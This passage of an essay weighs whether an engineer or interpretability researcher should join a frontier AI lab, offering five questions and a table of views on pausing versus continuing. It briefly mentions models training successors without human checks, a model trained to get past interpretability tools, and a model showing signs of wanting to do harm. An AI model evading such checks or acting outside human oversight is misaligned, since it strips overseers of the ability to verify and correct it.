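- **Being better than the alternative.** This assumes that she won't speed up the company's progress, that her safety work will succeed, and that she couldn't do more good outside, for example in policy.

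Events in 2026 partly support these replies. Coxon had no proof of misconduct to reveal, and he said he would respect his confidentiality agreement, although he wished he could discuss the real figures. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still reached more than 100 million people. Hubinger and Marks publicly criticised their employer's prospects without leaving, and more than a thousand people signed the July letter, so employees may be able to speak out more than once.

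The case for always refusing is also much stronger for some jobs than for others. A pretraining team plainly makes models more capable. An interpretability team might mostly provide an excuse for further training, but that depends on the team, and an applicant can investigate it.

### Five questions about an offer

Suppose one company makes offers to a pretraining engineer and an interpretability researcher. Each of them could ask five questions, in this order.

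1. What does the role mainly advance? The engineer's work advances capabilities, whatever the company's stated mission. The researcher should ask who used her team's last few findings and what they did with them. If the findings helped somebody decide whether to release a model, the job is largely safety work. If they mostly helped to design the next model, it is largely capabilities work under another name. Training on people's ratings, for instance, began partly as safety research and made chatbots much easier to sell.

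2. What would happen without you? They can ask how long the job has been vacant and how strong the other candidates are. A strong runner-up reduces the good that the researcher would add as well as the harm that the engineer would add. People are tempted to count themselves as replaceable when the work is harmful and as indispensable when it is useful. An engineer who hopes to do good by being more careful than her replacement has to show that the company would let her care make a difference.

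3. What could you say or stop from inside? Both should read the confidentiality terms before signing and ask whether they could speak to regulators. Sharma wrote two internal documents on safety and accountability that he would like to share, but his agreements forbid it. The engineer could refuse to start a training run, though a colleague could start it instead. The researcher might have more power if the company needs her team's approval before training continues. She should ask when the team last delayed a model. If it never has, either every model was satisfactory or its objections carry no weight, and she needs to find out which.

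4. What would make you leave? It is best to write this down before the first day, as specifically as possible. Rotblat had joined for a reason that facts could remove, and when they did, he knew what to do. The engineer might decide to leave if models begin training their successors without people checking the work. The researcher might leave if the company advertises her tools as proof of safety when she doesn't believe it, or trains a model to get past them. Neither should set the date for reconsidering just after a block of shares becomes hers, and each could give her list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

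5. What else could you do? The fair comparison is with the best real alternative, which may be an independent evaluator, a university, a government institute or a company that builds medical tools. The engineer's skills are useful in all of these. The researcher can study models whose parameters are public, but she would lose access to the most capable ones, which may matter a great deal for her work. Time matters too. Coxon would ideally do safety research, but he thinks there isn't enough time left for it and that only political action will slow the companies.

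Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal answer to the fourth question in an interview quoted below Carlsmith's essay. He said he would not stop at any fixed level of capability. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to take part and turn to safety research. If he didn't know what it wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments to act or other companies to stop. Someone who accepts the objection would consider not knowing reason enough to stop, whereas by Karnofsky's standard a person could keep working on systems she doesn't understand for as long as her rivals seemed unlikely to stop too.

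### How the main views change the answer

The same facts about a job lead to different decisions, depending on what a person thinks of the objection.

| View | Pretraining engineer | Interpretability researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until understanding improves | Decline | Do the research outside, or join only if the findings can stop a training run |
| Build a different kind of system | Decline, and work on the alternative | Join if the work would also help to check the alternative |
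| Continue, and make understanding catch up | Accept only if the company will slow down when its tools lag behind | Accept, if the work is mainly used for safety |
| Rely on testing and ordinary engineering | Accept, if the controls and the intended uses are sound | Accept, though work on testing or security may be more useful |
| Stopping would cost more lives than it saves | Accept, unless extra speed adds more danger than it saves in lives | Accept, especially if the work allows a safe launch sooner |

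The third row is less favourable to the engineer than it may seem. Amodei's case for continuing depends on interpretability maturing in time, and each improvement in pretraining brings the deadline closer. An engineer who finds his argument convincing therefore has a reason to ask for a transfer to the interpretability team, or at least to prefer a company that has shown it will delay a model. She might answer that a company has to stay ahead to influence the others. If so, she should be able to say what it has persuaded them to do, and whether that justified her part in speeding up development.

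The first row is less simple for the researcher than for the engineer. People who want a halt until understanding improves need someone to do her kind of research, so they can object only to where she does it. If she could do it nearly as well at a university, they have good reason to want her there. If she can answer her question only by studying the company's own models, she has to weigh what she would learn against the help and reassurance her work would provide for the next training run. The answer may change, for example if the company stops letting her publish.

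A person who favours ordinary engineering can't accept every offer either. She would still want to know whether the barriers around dangerous tests are adequate, which OpenAI's weren't in July, and whether staff can report a fault without losing their jobs. Someone who counts the deaths that delay would cause has to ask whether her own job would help prevent them. An engineer who makes a shopping assistant slightly more persuasive doesn't bring a cure for cancer noticeably closer, even at a company whose president often talks about finding one.
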